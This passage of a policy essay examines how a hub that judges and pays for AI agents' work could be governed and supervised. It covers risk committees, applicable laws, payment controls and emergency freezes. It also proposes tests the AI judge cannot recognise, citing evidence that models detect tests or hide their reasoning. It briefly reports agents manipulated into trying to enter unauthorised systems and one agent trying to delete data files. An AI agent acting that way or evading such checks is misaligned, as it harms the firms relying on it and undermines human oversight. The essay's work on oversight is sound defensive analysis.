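| Participants | $3m for extra collateral | $1.5m | No |
| Outsiders | none | $4.5m | Yes |
| Total | $5m | $6.15m | Yes |

Owners and participants would both vote against raising margin, even though it is worthwhile overall. If the participants bought the hub, their result would be the first two rows combined, which is still a loss.

Users who own a hub have less to gain from cutting margin requirements to win business, because they bear the losses as well as receive the fees. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, the parent of the Treasury clearinghouse FICC, is owned by its users, while CME is owned by ordinary shareholders. But established users may write rules that keep newcomers out. In an agent hub, large platforms could require long track records, which new suppliers lack.

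Participants who don't own a clearinghouse can still influence it through its risk committee. Under EU law, the committee includes members, clients and independent directors, and no group may have a majority. The committee only advises, but the clearinghouse must tell its supervisor promptly if the board rejects the committee's advice. At least a third of the board must be independent, which makes it harder for directors to put their own trades first, as some reportedly did in Kuala Lumpur. But this doesn't require independent directors to represent outsiders, since directors normally owe their duties to the company.

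Participants in an agent hub would also disagree about rulings. Buyers gain from strict judges and suppliers from lenient ones, while a platform that resells work might want strict judges when it buys and lenient ones when it sells. A committee with equal seats for buyers and suppliers could approve the judging rules, but it should have no say in individual cases. If the hub also guarantees payments, the judges should be independent of its finance staff too, because a lenient ruling can save the hub money.

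### Which laws could reach an agent hub

We found no law in the main financial centres written for a hub that judges agents' work. Whether an existing law applies would depend on which jobs the hub does.

| Law | What could bring a hub under it | What could leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing law | Guaranteeing contracts traded on financial markets, such as futures on server time | Guaranteeing one-off jobs, such as bug fixes |
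| Payment law | Holding or moving customers' money | Only sending instructions to an outside escrow service |
| EU and UK rules for critical suppliers | Official designation as vital to financial firms | Serving mainly software firms, shops or hospitals |
| EU AI Act | Using an AI judge to resolve disputes, possibly | Using only fixed checks and people |

The first row depends on how the EU's clearing law, EMIR, defines the firms it covers. They stand between the parties to contracts "traded on one or more financial markets", and an order for a software module hardly fits that description. A hub that guaranteed such orders for a fee might instead count as an insurer, which would put it under a supervisor with little experience of netting.

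Payment law mainly protects customers' money. A licensed hub would have to safeguard the funds it held, but licensing wouldn't involve checking whether its rulings were right. EU payment law also exempts technical providers that never take possession of the money. A hub that decides what an escrow service should pay, as in the RAILS model, might therefore need no payment licence. In Britain, the Treasury can bring an important payment system under the Bank of England's supervision, but the hub would have to count as a payment system.

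The rules for critical technology suppliers come closer to what an agent hub needs, because they deal with dependence on one company. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers, and regulators can then set rules for them and give them orders. Both regimes exist to protect the financial system, so neither would apply to a hub that banks didn't depend on, even if it ruled on most of Europe's outsourced software work.

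The EU AI Act treats some AI systems used in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk, so they must keep logs and allow human oversight. A hub's AI judge might qualify when it decides a contested case. A routine check before payment is less clearly dispute resolution, and most of the hub's rulings would be routine.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, identify a problem that would remain even if one of these laws applied. Regulation usually holds a firm responsible for risks it can foresee and control, but with autonomous AI, the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it has much of the knowledge, and some faults appear only when their products are combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also regulate the suppliers. The supervisor of an agent hub could then question the supplier of the AI judge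 directly instead of going through the hub, which may know little about the model. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

### Twelve voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, sets out 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, including clearinghouses. The practices range from board oversight to the management of outside suppliers. The report warns that suppliers may change the model behind a service without adequate notice, and that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. It also warns that people can't realistically watch every decision in real time once a firm uses many agents.

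An agent hub could directly adopt several of the FSB's recommended practices. Each agent would have its own identifier and only the access its task needs. A person would approve payments above a set amount, and the firm would record each agent's important steps. The FSB also recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything, since they may no longer be reading the cases.

One of its case studies suggests that human approval works best when applied to rules rather than individual decisions. A large bank uses an AI agent to propose rules for detecting card fraud, and staff approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the rules, and fraud losses over half a year were more than 20% lower than in the same period a year earlier. Staff could not approve each of the millions of payments the bank processes a day, but they can read the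 rules. People at an agent hub could likewise approve each new judging rule and review individual rulings only on appeal or in a sample.

The FSB published the final version in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that it gives more attention to agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, but that the practices are still voluntary. A hub's operator could therefore ignore them without breaking any rule. In one case study, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

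### Registering agents and cutting them off

A more forceful proposal is to supervise the agents through the payment system. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton argued in 2025 that an agent without access to money can't do much at scale. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments operations and was writing on Bank Underground, a blog where staff give their own views. Denton's suggestions include registering every wallet an agent controls, capping the number or value of its payments, flagging unusual activity, and preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Denton points out that the authorities could relax these controls if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared.

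Caps would need to apply to operators as well as wallets. In the x402 data, one funder supplied 337 wallets, so a daily limit of $1,000 per wallet would have let that funder spend $337,000 a day. Caps would also miss small mistakes, such as a purchase in one of Denton's examples, where an agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user. Agents could avoid registered wallets by using cryptocurrency, but Denton expects them to need ordinary money for most purchases, so the exchanges would remain a point of control.

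The emergency power works because so many payments pass through a few companies, which would also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. A government could use it against a critic's business, or an intruder could use it to stop a whole industry. Honest mistakes would do harm too. Suppose 100 of a million agent wallets are dangerous. A monitoring system that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would freeze about 1,000 harmless wallets, or about eleven in twelve of all the wallets it froze.

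A freeze could also cause the defaults that supervisors want to prevent. It would be safer to block new commitments first and let the operator pay existing debts to verified creditors. An emergency freeze could expire after 24 hours unless a second body renewed it and gave written reasons that the operator could challenge. To stop a fast-moving theft, officials might have to halt every payment at once, but they should need stronger evidence to do so.

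### When the coordinator is an AI system

A supervisor can question the staff who set margin at a clearinghouse. Asking for reasons is less useful when an AI system sets collateral and decides disputes. Reed and colleagues note that a model can give a plausible explanation that may not reflect how it reached its answer. The supervisor would do better to rerun the decision.

A supervisor could test the hub's rulings by rerunning past disputes with one fact changed at a time. The hub would have to keep the evidence, the exact model version, its settings and anything it had stored from earlier cases. If swapping two suppliers' names changes the winner, the system is probably biased or unstable, and repeating the test several times should show which. This is far quicker than waiting for small suppliers to pool hundreds of results. But the test fails if the model's provider has withdrawn the old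 version, so the hub's contract should guarantee access to it for at least as long as anyone can challenge a ruling.

The supervisor would also need tests that the system can't recognise. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions only then. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Test jobs would therefore have to look like real business, with ordinary operators, payment histories and money. If the system wrongly favours a platform in 1% of cases, the supervisor needs about 300 such tests for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, so a few demonstrations at the hub's offices would prove very little.

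Updates to the hub also need control, but the 60 days' notice that American clearinghouses give would be too slow for a security fix. The hub could install urgent fixes immediately and report them the same day, while changes to how it evaluates agents' work would need approval and a trial on a small share of cases. It would have to keep the previous version ready to restore throughout. Its contract with the model supplier should also forbid unannounced changes, or the model that evaluates the work might change without the hub operator's knowledge.

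People who lose a case should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to overturn it. If a hub makes 10,000 rulings a day and participants appeal 2% of them, reviewers have 200 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, that takes nine people working eight-hour days. Two reviewers could give that much time to only 48 of the cases, so most appeals would get a cursory review or none.

Finally, the supervisor needs a way to suspend the system without relying on the system itself. In a design like RAILS, the simplest place for the switch is the escrow service, which could refuse the hub's payment instructions. Suspension can also be partial. The FSB describes controls that gradually hand work back to people, so the hub could stop ruling on large jobs while continuing with simple ones.

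### A faulty update on Monday morning

Suppose the hub handles 10,000 jobs a day at an average fee of $100. It normally finds 500 of them defective and misses another ten. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the supplier of its AI judge changes the model without telling anyone. The new version accepts test logs in one common format even when they show that no test ran. A fifth of all jobs use that format, so the hub now pays for about 100 more defective jobs each day. The supervisor has been submitting 50 disguised defective jobs a day.

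| Signal | Normal day | First day after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that the hub finds defective | 500 | 400 |
| Appeals | 200 | 220 |
| Disguised test jobs that wrongly pass | 1 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

Appeals barely rise, because most clients won't discover the fault within a day, and suppliers whose bad work passed won't complain. Defective jobs drop sharply, but an alarm set to detect only increases would miss this, and staff might even welcome the apparent improvement. The disguised jobs are the clearest sign of the problem. By 6 p.m. about four of the first 19 have passed, and even three would be unusual.

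The hub's duty officer should be able to restore the old version without waiting for the board. The officer might hesitate, since doing so would mean admitting a mistake and may delay payments. Participants can stop sending new jobs, but they can't stop rulings on work already under way. The model's supplier could reverse the change, but other customers may want to keep it. That leaves the supervisor to order a halt, which today it could do only if an existing law covered the hub.

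By 6 p.m. the hub has made about 3,750 rulings. Roughly 750 involve the affected format, and about 38 of those approved defective work. If payments stay provisional for 24 hours, none is final yet. The hub can freeze the 750 payments, rejudge the jobs with the old version and correct the agents' records, so that no agent gets lower collateral for defective work. Agents can continue with unfinished jobs, which the hub can judge with the old version when they are done. As in an outage, deadlines should pause until the corrected rulings arrive.

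If the old version is gone, 2,000 new jobs a day will need another judge. Human review at ten minutes per job would take 333 hours a day, so the hub would have to turn away most new work in that format. If nobody notices the fault for a week, about 600 bad jobs will have passed the appeal deadline, and clients will have paid $60,000 for them. The hub should refund that money from its own capital, because it made the mistake and no participant had defaulted. Damage from using the faulty software could cost far more.

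In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses jointly simulated the collapse of a participant they all shared (ESMA, 2026). ESMA helped design and monitor the exercise with German, American and British authorities. An agent hub would also need drills that simulate errors by the hub itself while its participants are working properly.

### Who checks the supervisor

The supervisor can also make mistakes, such as stopping a sound hub or leaving a dangerous one running because a halt would be unpopular. Courts can correct some of these mistakes afterwards, as the Swedish court did when it reduced Nasdaq Clearing's fine. The *Principles* also set five responsibilities for the authorities, including having enough powers and resources and cooperating with each other. The International Monetary Fund reviews how countries meet these responsibilities.

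These checks are too slow for a supervisor that can halt thousands of payments in a minute. An independent inspector could review every emergency order within days and publish the results once secrecy was no longer needed. The inspector would also need to see the disguised test jobs, since officials who run false identities inside a market could misuse those identities. If the supervisor uses AI to check the hub's rulings, it should choose a model that makes different errors from the hub's judge.

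A hub with users in many countries also raises the question of whose supervisor may stop it. The country where the hub is based has the most direct power over it but may care least about foreign users. EU clearinghouses have supervisory colleges, in which several authorities share information and give opinions. A college for the hub could agree in advance that any member may order a short halt but a longer one needs a majority.

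Voluntary audits of AI companies would fill little of this gap. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That deadline falls a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The commitments wouldn't cover a hub run by anyone else. Even if one of the six ran the hub, an audit of the company's internal controls might not examine the hub's collateral or rulings. An audit of the company that supplied the AI judge could still help, particularly if it checked whether the company told customers about model changes before they took effect.
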